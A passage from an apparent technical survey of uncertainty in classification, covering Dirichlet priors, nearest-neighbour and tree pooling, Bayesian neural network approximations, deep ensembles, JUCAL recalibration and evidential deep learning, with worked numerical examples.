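| Haldane | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Berger and colleagues give a more extreme example, with 1,000 classes and only three observations, two in one class and one in another. Under the Jeffreys prior, those two classes together have a posterior probability of only 0.008, because the prior adds half a count to each of the 998 empty classes, or 499 in total. The uniform prior gives the two classes even less. Adding 1/K to each class instead gives them a probability of about 0.75.

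*Distribution of Mutual Information* lists the 1/K prior under Perks's name. Berger and colleagues get roughly the same value by choosing the symmetric Dirichlet prior that keeps the posterior for each class close to that class's reference posterior. A physics paper, *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background* (2015), puts the best value at about 0.8/K.

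The Haldane prior adds nothing to the counts, so the posterior mean equals the observed share. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) extends an argument by the physicist Edwin Jaynes that leads uniquely to this prior. But if any class has no labels, the posterior density integrates to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution. The prior therefore fails when labels are scarce, which is when knowing the width of Q is most useful.

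None of these priors is neutral in every respect. In an eight-class example, *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* shows that the uniform prior puts most of its mass on the upper half of an index that measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. A learner with this prior therefore assigns high probability to high aleatoric uncertainty before it sees any data. The 1/K prior instead puts more of its mass near the corners and edges of the simplex.

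If many inputs have several labels each, the data can help choose the prior, because they show how often labels for the same input agree. Berger and colleagues describe a hierarchical version, in which the learner puts a prior on the common Dirichlet parameter and infers its value. The imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of priors instead of choosing one.

The prior is usually chosen to be a Dirichlet distribution for convenience. Diniz, De Bock and Van Camp, in *Characterizing Dirichlet priors*, discuss a more principled justification, due to the logician W. E. Johnson. Suppose the labels are exchangeable, no finite sequence has probability zero, and the learner can learn from experience. Suppose also that the predicted probability of a class depends only on its own count and the total number of labels. With more than two classes, the prior must then be a Dirichlet distribution.

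Johnson's condition is plausible for the faces of a die but less so for image classes, some of which are much more alike than others. After ten votes for "husky", an eleventh voter seems more likely to say "malamute" than "teapot", but under Johnson's condition the ten votes cannot raise the probability of one relative to the other.

### When each input has only one label

Most training sets offer nothing like 51 votes per image. One "cat" label among ten classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.18 under the uniform prior, 0.25 under Jeffreys and 0.55 under Perks, so the prior determines most of the answer. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, contrast coin tossing, where many observations bear on one parameter, with ordinary machine learning, where there is usually at most one observation at each input. (They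 also show that minimising a common type of loss on the same counts produces a point mass instead of a posterior.)

More data of this kind does not by itself solve the problem, because labels from different inputs provide little information about the spread of Q. If no photograph appears twice, a learner cannot tell whether every photograph has θ = ½ or whether each has a definite label and a random half are positive. A learner that allows for both cases cannot report a narrow distribution around ½, however large the training set.

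*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a method outputs an interval for θ at a new input and guarantees that the interval contains θ at least 90% of the time, on average over new inputs, whatever process produced the data. If no single input has positive probability, the interval must also contain the label, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. When θ is near ½, such intervals have to be wide, and their average width does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

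Repeated inputs change this, even if there are only a few. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that the intervals can shrink if M, the number of distinct inputs that commonly occur, is much smaller than n², the square of the sample size. The condition involves n² because the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the sample size. A sample of 1,000 from 10,000 equally likely inputs misses about 90% of the inputs but contains around 50 matching pairs. Their method uses these repeats to estimate how far a fitted model is from the truth, and so how wide the intervals need to be. Photographs hardly ever match pixel for pixel, so an image classifier needs assumptions about which inputs are alike.

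### Pooling labels in a leaf

The simplest assumption is that θ is constant within a region of similar inputs. Bengs and colleagues point out that decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods both make this assumption, which reduces the problem in each region to estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a petal is longer than 2.5 cm, until it reaches a leaf. If the leaf contains four training examples, three of them positive, a uniform prior gives a Beta(4, 2) posterior over the probability of the positive class for every new input that reaches it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) uses the posterior mean, (n_k + 1)/(n + K), as each tree's probability for class k, where n_k of the leaf's n examples belong to class k and K is the number of classes. The mean alone does not show how many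 examples the leaf contains. Leaves with one positive out of one, three out of four and 199 out of 298 all have a mean of ⅔, but their posterior standard deviations are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.03.

The scoring rule also matters most in small leaves. *Combining Predictions under Uncertainty* (2022) simulates a leaf as it fills with examples, each with a 75% chance of being positive. After the first example, the raw share of positives is either 0 or 1, whereas Laplace's correction gives ⅓ or ⅔. A third score, computed from the plausibility of each class, follows Laplace's fairly closely but varies more while the leaf is small.

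Trees add a difficulty because the learning algorithm usually chooses the questions using the same labels that it later counts. Suppose θ is ½ everywhere. An algorithm that searches for pure leaves will still find some, and a pure leaf with four positives gives Beta(5, 1), which has a mean of 0.83. The update treats these labels as a random sample, but the algorithm selected the leaf because its labels agreed. Counting labels from a separate sample avoids this, but leaves fewer examples for building the tree.

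### Choosing the neighbourhood

Nearest-neighbour methods draw a new region around each input. Suppose the labels near some input are as follows, with a uniform prior throughout.

| Nearest neighbours | Positive labels | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 24 | Beta(25, 17) | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 200 | Beta(201, 201) | 0.50 | 0.02 |

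The input and the training data are the same in every row, yet the standard deviation falls by a factor of seven. If the true θ at this input is 0.75, it lies within half a standard deviation of the first mean and ten standard deviations from the last. The posterior accounts for the limited number of labels but relies on the assumption that all the neighbours share one θ. Widening the neighbourhood makes Q narrower and that assumption less accurate.

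A best size exists if θ changes smoothly and one knows how smoothly. Barber quotes the classical result that, if θ can change only at a limited rate, the error of the best nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with two features and 4,096 times as much with ten. When the smoothness is unknown, no interval at a given input can be both valid for rough functions and as narrow as possible for smooth ones.

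How the neighbourhood is defined matters as well as its size. With a fixed number of neighbours, the total concentration is the same for every input, even one far from all the training data. A window of fixed radius contains fewer labels where data are sparse, and an empty window returns the prior. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, use such windows with a different measure of uncertainty, also based on the positive and negative counts. They find the width "difficult to assess", so they set it to match a chosen average number of neighbours, and they assign maximum epistemic uncertainty to an empty window.

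A neighbour's label can also count for less the further away it is. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a rule in which a neighbour at distance d gives its own class a weight of 0.8 × exp(−γd²) and leaves the rest uncommitted. This makes epistemic uncertainty higher in sparse regions, but the rule requires choosing γ. Some neural networks learn "virtual counts" for each input. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, note that these enter the Dirichlet update as real counts do, but that treating the resulting concentration as a calibrated measure of uncertainty needs separate justification.

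One can also treat the number of neighbours as unknown. Giving equal weight to the three posteriors in the table produces a distribution with a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.13, much wider than the posterior from 40 or 400 neighbours alone. *A Bayesian reassessment of nearest-neighbour classification* (2008) builds a probability model of how each point's label depends on its neighbours' labels and infers the number of neighbours from the data. On a two-class dataset from the statistician Brian Ripley, the method divides the plane into an area for each class and a zone where the class remains uncertain.

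## Computing the distribution from a Bayesian classifier or an ensemble

Pooling labels requires a rule about which inputs are alike. A neural network learns this rule during training, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the class probabilities for every input. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training labels but give different class probabilities for a new input. A Bayesian classifier turns these differences into a second-order distribution.

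### From weights to points on the simplex

Let w be the full list of weights, and f(x, w) the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs for input x. The learner starts with a prior p(w), usually a Gaussian centred on zero, and updates it on the training set D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) is the entry of f(xᵢ, w) for the observed label yᵢ, so the product is the joint probability of the training labels under the weights w.

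Q is the distribution of f(x, w) when w follows this posterior. The probability it gives to a region A of the simplex is the total posterior probability of the weights that send x into A:

Q(A) = ∫ 1[f(x, w) ∈ A] p(w | D) dw

The bracketed term equals 1 if the output lies in A and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, but sampling approximates it:

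1. Draw a set of weights w from the posterior.
2. Run x through the network with those weights and record the output θ = f(x, w).
3. Repeat with fresh weights until there are M points on the simplex.

The M points are a sample from Q, and their average estimates the mean prediction. For example, suppose only three settings of the weights are plausible, and consider the probability of "cat" for two photographs.

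| Weights | Posterior probability | "Cat", photograph A | "Cat", photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| w₂ | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| w₃ | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

A learner that kept only the most probable weights, w₁, would output 0.90 for both photographs. The full posterior gives a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.01 for A, and a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.30 for B.

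A posterior can be spread over very different weights while Q is narrow, because different weights can produce the same θ. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes w but not the outputs.

The number of draws matters more for the width of Q than for its centre. If the draws are roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation estimated from five draws is typically off by about a third, and an estimate from 50 draws is off by about a tenth.

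The hard step is drawing from the posterior. The methods below differ mainly in how they replace it.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats w as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. As it repeats this process, the distribution of accepted positions approaches the true posterior. The method takes a lot of computation because every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set.

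Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this computation once to obtain a reference for methods that need less computation. They used 512 specialised processors to run three independent chains for a 20-layer classifier of CIFAR10 images. Each sample took 70,248 steps. After discarding the first 50 samples of each chain, they kept 240 per chain, or 720 in total. The run used as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

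Comparing the variation between chains with the variation within each one tests whether the chains reached the same distribution. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the test images, the ratio was below 1.1, close to the ideal value of 1. Some individual weights failed the same test badly.

The chains agree less on unusual inputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) used the same samples to classify corrupted CIFAR10 images and found that the three chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption examined. So even this reference is uncertain for unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

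An accurately computed posterior can also predict poorly. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on heavily corrupted images, the averaged predictions of all their samples were less accurate than those of a single conventionally trained network. A posterior is only as good as the prior and model used to compute it, and neither accounted for corrupted images.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method that needs less computation, adds noise to ordinary training steps computed on small batches of data. It usually omits the accept-or-reject step, so its samples are biased.

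### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions q(w), most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its means and variances to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term is larger when q puts more probability on weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the expression is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the posterior, and it is then easy to draw samples from q.

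The method doubles the number of parameters to learn, because each weight needs both a mean and a variance (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). It still takes far less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. When the method fails, q is usually too narrow, because the divergence penalises q heavily for covering regions where the posterior is almost zero but much less for missing part of the posterior. A single Gaussian therefore tends to settle on one group of solutions. Izmailov and colleagues found that even one of their chains moved through a region too complicated in shape for a single Gaussian to describe.

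### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and assumes that the trained weights ŵ are at a peak of the posterior. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ. H measures curvature. If the fit quickly gets worse when a weight changes, the curvature is high and the variance is small.

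For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it, most commonly by treating only the last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of features h, and the last layer computes a score, or logit, for each class. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, a logit has mean ŵ·h and variance hᵀΣh, where Σ is the covariance of those weights. If all layers are uncertain, a linear approximation of the network again gives Gaussian logits.

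With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the class probability is θ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function of z. If z has mean μ and variance σ², a standard approximation for the mean prediction is

θ̄ ≈ sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πσ²/8) )

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, use this formula and extend it to more than two classes. When μ = 2 and σ² = 9, the square root in the formula is about 2.13, so the scaled logit is 0.94 and the mean probability is about 0.72. With the same μ and σ² = 0.25, the scaled logit is 1.91 and the mean probability is about 0.87.

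| Variance of the logit | Mean of θ | Standard deviation of θ | Chance that θ is below ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.003% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 25% |

Although the logit is Gaussian, Q is far from bell-shaped when the logit's variance is 9. About 47% of Q's mass lies above 0.9 and 8% below 0.1.

In the last-layer version, the mean and the standard deviation of the logit often grow together far from the training data, because in many networks the features grow in proportion to the distance from the data. The scaled logit then approaches a limit, which prevents complete certainty but does not guarantee a sensible answer. If the features in the example above keep growing, the mean probability levels off at about 0.74 when the original variance was 9, but only at 0.998 when it was 0.25.

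The typical failures come from the starting assumptions. The Gaussian describes only the region around one solution. The last-layer version also treats the earlier layers as known, so if they give an unfamiliar photograph the same features as a familiar one, Q will be the same for both.

With more than two classes, classifiers usually end with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. Its mean has no exact formula when the logits follow a Gaussian, so most implementations estimate it by sampling. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the computation needed for a given precision grows with the number of classes and must be repeated for every prediction. They instead train the network with a sigmoid for each class, divided by the sum of the sigmoids. Applying the formula above to each class and normalising then approximates the mean without sampling.

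### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. Each pass through the network uses a different random subset, and the outputs serve as draws from Q. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) switched off each hidden unit with probability ½ and made 30 passes per input. They got the same results with ten passes.

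Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, and researchers often interpret it as a rough form of variational inference. But the spread of the resulting distribution depends on the dropout rate r. Suppose a unit contributes c to a logit on average, and the network scales up the surviving units to keep that average constant. Randomly dropping the unit then adds a variance of c² × r/(1 − r). For the same weights, a rate of 0.5 gives a standard deviation three times that from a rate of 0.1. More data can narrow the distribution only by changing the weights, because the dropout rate stays the same.

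### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Q is then a set of M equally weighted points, one for each network's output. The recipe is simple, but it multiplies the cost of training and prediction by M. (Some researchers reduce the second cost by training one network to imitate the ensemble.)

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained 100 such networks on a ten-class image dataset. The probability of the correct class varied widely across the networks for a difficult picture of a car, but much less for an easier picture of a deer.

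Ensembles have a good practical record. In a recent benchmark in *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found them clearly better than a single network at recognising unfamiliar images. Ensembles typically fail when all the members make the same mistake. The members share a design, a dataset and a training procedure, so their agreement may reflect what they have in common rather than what the data establish.

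### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to the samples

A list of points is awkward to store and has no density. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki therefore fit a Dirichlet distribution to the outputs of an ensemble by matching means and variances. Let m be the mean probability of a class across the members and v its variance. Rearranging the Dirichlet variance formula gives

α₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1

and multiplying α₀ by each class's mean gives its parameter. They can then refine the result by maximum likelihood. The same matching works for a Gaussian over logits. In the worked example, a logit variance of 0.25 leads to about Beta(30, 4.4), and a variance of 9 to about Beta(0.66, 0.26).

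Compressing the samples into a Beta distribution can misrepresent them. Suppose five members of an ensemble give class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, and the Beta distribution that matches both is about Beta(0.28, 0.28). It puts 58% of its mass below 0.1 or above 0.9, on probabilities more extreme than any member predicted.

With three or more classes, each class usually implies a different α₀. Mucsányi and colleagues combine the values with a geometric mean. For example, an ensemble might give class 1 a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and classes 2 and 3 means of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.15. The three implied values of α₀ are about 2,500, 7.3 and 7.3, and their geometric mean is about 51. The fitted Dirichlet has standard deviations of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06, which is about seven times the ensemble's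 value for class 1 and less than half its value for the other two.

An older shortcut, the Laplace bridge, maps the Gaussian over logits directly to a Dirichlet distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues report that it is not guaranteed to be accurate and does much worse than sampling.

Using a separate Dirichlet distribution for each input also loses how the predictions for different inputs are related. If the ensemble members that classify one photograph as a husky also classify another as a husky, learning the label of the first gives information about the second. The ensemble retains that information because we know which network made each prediction.

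### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

An ensemble has no explicit prior and does not use Bayes' rule. If it still approximates a posterior, that is a reason to trust the width of Q.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as an approximation to the posterior made of equally weighted points at local peaks. Izmailov and colleagues provide some support for this. Their deep ensembles gave predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did, though still clearly different. Unlike a single Gaussian, which describes one peak, an ensemble can reach several.

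But the weights on those peaks are generally wrong. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove this for an idealised form of training. Each local minimum of the training loss has a basin, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. A member's probability of ending at a given minimum is the probability that its random starting point lies in that basin. If one solution has 90% of the posterior probability but only half of the starting points lie in its basin, about half the members will end there, however large the ensemble. Wild and colleagues conclude that the procedure is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

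They also explain that this error may be hard to notice in practice because the correct weights hardly matter when there are far fewer members than minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 local minima, they compared 20 members of an ordinary ensemble with 20 members of two versions that approach a well-defined optimum in theory. Sixteen of the 20 were alone in their minimum, and all three methods left the members in almost the same places. On eight real regression datasets, no method was consistently best.

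Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite verdict by letting the data choose the prior, an approach known as empirical Bayes. They choose the prior π that gives the training data the highest average probability,

p_π(D) = E_{w∼π}[p(D | w)]

An average cannot exceed the largest value it contains, so the best priors put all their mass on weights with the highest possible likelihood. Because these weights all have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. So if every member of an ensemble fits the data as well as possible, the distribution that gives each member equal probability is both one of the best priors and an exact posterior. This does not contradict Wild and colleagues, because they keep the prior fixed.

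The proof is correct, but it does not justify the width of Q. A prior with all its mass on one best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions, as does an ensemble of 50 identical copies of that network, and both have zero epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by their criterion, that it does not identify which one gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such strong priors arguably trivialise Bayesian inference. For the purposes of a second-order distribution, Wild and colleagues have the better argument. An ensemble is useful for finding several good solutions, but whether their spread is right has to be tested empirically.

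### What changes the spread

The prior can change Q a lot while hardly affecting the mean prediction. Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior over the weights and found that accuracy stayed high across a wide range. They suggest that a large variance favours networks that make very confident predictions, and that averaging these predictions still gives a sensible mean. For some CIFAR10 test images, the probability of the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0 across their samples. Q then has its mass near the corners, so nearly all of the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge. With a different prior, the mean prediction could be much the same while more of the uncertainty is attributed to the image.

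Training choices have similar effects on ensembles. According to *JUCAL*, training each member on a different random resample of the data, rather than the full dataset, should increase disagreement. Too much regularisation, meaning penalties that keep the fitted function simple, usually makes an ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Most designers choose these settings for accuracy, so the amount of disagreement is largely a by-product.

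Ensemble size has a smaller effect, provided that each network counts as one draw. The average squared distance of M members from their own mean is, on average, 1 − 1/M times the true variance, so it is 20% too low for five members and 2% too low for 50. Disagreement shrinks much more if each draw is itself an average of several networks, because the average of M independent draws has 1/M of the variance. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, this disagreement shrank steadily and became somewhat worse at separating CIFAR10 images from photographs of house numbers. Comparing the individual networks recovers the disagreement lost by averaging within groups.

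Kirsch also suggests, more troublingly, that a large network may do this averaging internally, which would hide the separate predictions. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and varied the networks' width. The predictions of wider networks differed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, although their accuracy was about the same. He then searched a single network of the greatest width for ten different parts that each classified digits well. The predictions of these parts differed almost as much as those of ten separately trained networks of the same width.

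The experiment shows that one wide network contains several solutions that disagree. Because the search rewarded parts for being different, it does not show that the network averages them. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible and mentions a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function under suitable conditions. Under other common starting conditions, however, the random initial functions still affect the learned functions away from the training data, so extreme width does not always eliminate disagreement.

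Fellaji and Pennerath had earlier varied the size of both the network and the training set, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST, it fell with more data but also fell with more weights. On CIFAR10, large networks trained on few images had low epistemic uncertainty, where they had expected it to be highest. In an ensemble of a more modern design, uncertainty rose as images were added when there were fewer than about a thousand training images.

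On CIFAR10, large networks trained on little data had lower epistemic uncertainty, on average, for images of house numbers than for CIFAR10 test images, so it identified unfamiliar inputs worse than guessing would. The same happened with small networks and plenty of data. On MNIST, unfamiliar images always had the higher average, and Kirsch found that wider networks separated them slightly better. A shrinking spread can therefore still rank inputs correctly, but its size no longer indicates how much the learner knows.

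Larger networks need not be more uncertain, because a larger network comes with a different prior over functions. The expectation about data has a firmer basis, since under a correct Bayesian model epistemic uncertainty falls on average as data accumulate. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found violations of both expectations and proposed a loss that pushes different ensemble members towards different classes. With this loss, uncertainty changed as expected with the amount of data and, to the authors' surprise, with network size too. They tested only simple networks and could not explain why uncertainty collapses in large ones.

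*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the same problem in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Their predictions were so similar across training runs that the ensemble did little more than smooth them. The measured epistemic uncertainty was small across standard designs and datasets, and even smaller than earlier work had reported for very large networks and ensembles.

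### Recalibrating an ensemble with JUCAL

If the spread depends on choices made without considering uncertainty, one can adjust it after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data. A constant above 1 makes every prediction less confident and a constant below 1 makes every prediction more confident, so temperature scaling cannot correct both errors in an ensemble that is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones.

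JUCAL uses two constants. Let f_m be the vector of logits from member m, and f̄ the average over the members. The adjusted class probabilities for member m are

θ_m = softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature applied to each member, and it mainly changes the aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the average, which changes how much the members disagree. The algorithm tries a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair whose mean prediction gives the held-out labels the highest likelihood. It needs only the members' outputs and takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

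Suppose two members of a two-class ensemble both give a logit of 2 for one input, but give logits of 1 and 3 for another. The mean predictions are 0.88 and 0.84. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the first pair of logits stays at 2 and the second moves to −1 and 5. The mean predictions are then 0.88 and 0.63, so the prediction becomes less certain only for the input on which the members disagreed.

The main tests of JUCAL used six text classification tasks, each with a full training set and one a tenth the size, for 12 datasets in total. An earlier project had fine-tuned language models of 17 to 770 million parameters on them. A greedy search selected ensembles of 5 or 50 members from these models. For the ensembles of 50, JUCAL gave a higher likelihood on the test labels than temperature scaling or no calibration on all 12 datasets. An ensemble of 5 with JUCAL also beat an ensemble of 50 with temperature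 scaling on most of the datasets, using about a tenth of the compute per prediction.

After recalibration, the 50-member ensembles had lower epistemic uncertainty on all six tasks when trained on the full training set than when trained on a tenth of it. Their aleatoric uncertainty did not change consistently. Both results are what we would expect from the definitions, which is encouraging after the results on collapsing ensembles.

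The held-out likelihood is still indirect evidence about Q. The likelihood of a single label depends only on the mean prediction, so the algorithm selects c₂ for its effect on that mean, not for the width of Q. The held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they provide no direct check on unfamiliar inputs. If all the members make the same wrong prediction, their distance from the average is zero, and no value of c₂ can increase it.

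## Training one network to output a Dirichlet distribution

Ensembles and sampling methods need several network passes for every prediction. Evidential deep learning (EDL) avoids this by training a single network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution, which for classification is nearly always a Dirichlet. One pass gives the parameters α₁, …, α_K, and simple formulas give the mean and variance without sampling.

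Malinin and Gales point out that an ordinary classifier already comes close to outputting a Dirichlet distribution. If z_k is the logit for class k and we set α_k = exp(z_k), the mean α_k/α₀ is exactly the softmax output. But adding 2 to every logit multiplies every α_k by about 7.4 and leaves the mean unchanged. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the mean probability of the observed label, so it cannot determine α₀. EDL methods change the loss, the training data or the output layer to give α₀ a definite value, and each method requires choices that the labels do not determine.

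### Evidence, belief and vacuity

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the name "evidential deep learning". The paper takes its terms from subjective logic, which builds on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. That theory divides a total mass of one among sets of possible answers. Mass on the set {cat} is belief that the label is "cat", while mass on the set of all classes represents not knowing which class is correct. The paper puts mass only on single classes and on the full set, and subjective logic translates these masses into a Dirichlet distribution.

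Let e_k ≥ 0 be the evidence for class k. Then

α_k = e_k + 1,  belief b_k = e_k / α₀,  vacuity u = K / α₀

The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one. With no evidence, every α_k is 1, so the Dirichlet distribution is flat and the vacuity is 1. The first formula is the one for updating a uniform prior with observed labels, except that e_k replaces the count n_k.

Suppose a network outputs the evidence (8, 1, 0) for an input with three possible classes.

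| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence e_k | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Parameter α_k | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Belief e_k/α₀ | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mean α_k/α₀ | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Here α₀ is 12, so the vacuity is 3/12 = 0.25. Each class's mean is its belief plus a third of the vacuity.

Vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence and the number of classes. Evidence of (3, 3, 3) also gives a vacuity of 0.25, although it favours no class. Nine units of evidence spread over ten classes would give a vacuity of 10/19, or about 0.53.

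The evidence is the output of the network's last layer, passed through a function that makes it nonnegative. Sensoy and colleagues use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while others use the exponential or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. The network computes these values rather than counting labelled examples, so whether an output of 8 deserves as much trust as eight real labels depends on the training.

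### The loss of Sensoy and colleagues

Let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let m_k = α_k/α₀ be the mean probability of class k. The main part of the loss is the squared distance between y and θ, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution:

E‖y − θ‖² = Σ_k (y_k − m_k)² + Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k) / (α₀ + 1)

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities.

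Suppose class 1 is correct in the example. The squared error is 0.25² + 0.17² + 0.08² ≈ 0.097. The variances add up to (0.188 + 0.139 + 0.076)/13 ≈ 0.031, so the loss before any penalty is about 0.128. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is smaller than the squared error for every class, and conclude that training prioritizes fitting the labels.

More evidence in the same proportions would reduce this loss. With evidence of (80, 10, 0), it falls to about 0.033, partly because the variance shrinks and partly because the added 1 for each class matters less. The loss can therefore be low even when the network assigns some evidence to the wrong classes, provided that the correct class has much more. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network learning to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A few sixes with the same circle may not be enough to undo this association,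 because weakening it would increase the loss on the many zeros.

They therefore add a penalty on misleading evidence:

λ_t × KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

Here α̃ is the parameter vector α with the entry for the correct class reset to 1, so the KL term does not penalize evidence for that class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when no misleading evidence remains. In the example, α̃ is (1, 2, 1), and the divergence is log 3 − 5/6 ≈ 0.265. At full weight, the penalty for a single unit of misleading evidence is about twice the rest of the loss.

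The weight λ_t is t/10 in training epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training data), up to a maximum of 1. It starts small because the full penalty could make the network settle too early on high uncertainty for examples that it would later have learned to classify.

The next table gives the loss at full weight for each possible label, and compares it with the loss for reporting no evidence.

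| Evidence | Correct class | Squared error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.097 | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.39 |
| (8, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.264 | 0.031 | 2.118 | 3.41 |
| (8, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.431 | 0.031 | 1.769 | 3.23 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Any | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.83 |

Suppose the true class probabilities are exactly the mean prediction, (0.75, 0.17, 0.08). The average loss for reporting evidence of (8, 1, 0) is then 1.13, and the network would do better to report no evidence. Halving the penalty weight lowers the average loss to 0.78, which makes reporting the evidence the better choice. The user's choice of weight therefore affects how much evidence the network reports, even for familiar inputs.

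Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error over two losses based on logarithms, which they found produced excessive belief and less stable performance. They left explaining why to future work.

In experiments, the evidential network classified handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy, about the same as competing methods. When an image of the digit 1 was rotated by between about 60 and 100 degrees, an ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 with high confidence, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. An evidential network trained on digits was also much less certain than competing methods when tested on letters.

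The result for letters is weaker evidence about Q than it appears. Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction so that they could compare all methods on the same scale. For a fixed mean, this entropy does not depend on α₀. The experiment therefore shows that the mean prediction had suitably high entropy, but it does not test whether the width of the Dirichlet distribution adds useful information.

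### Prior networks

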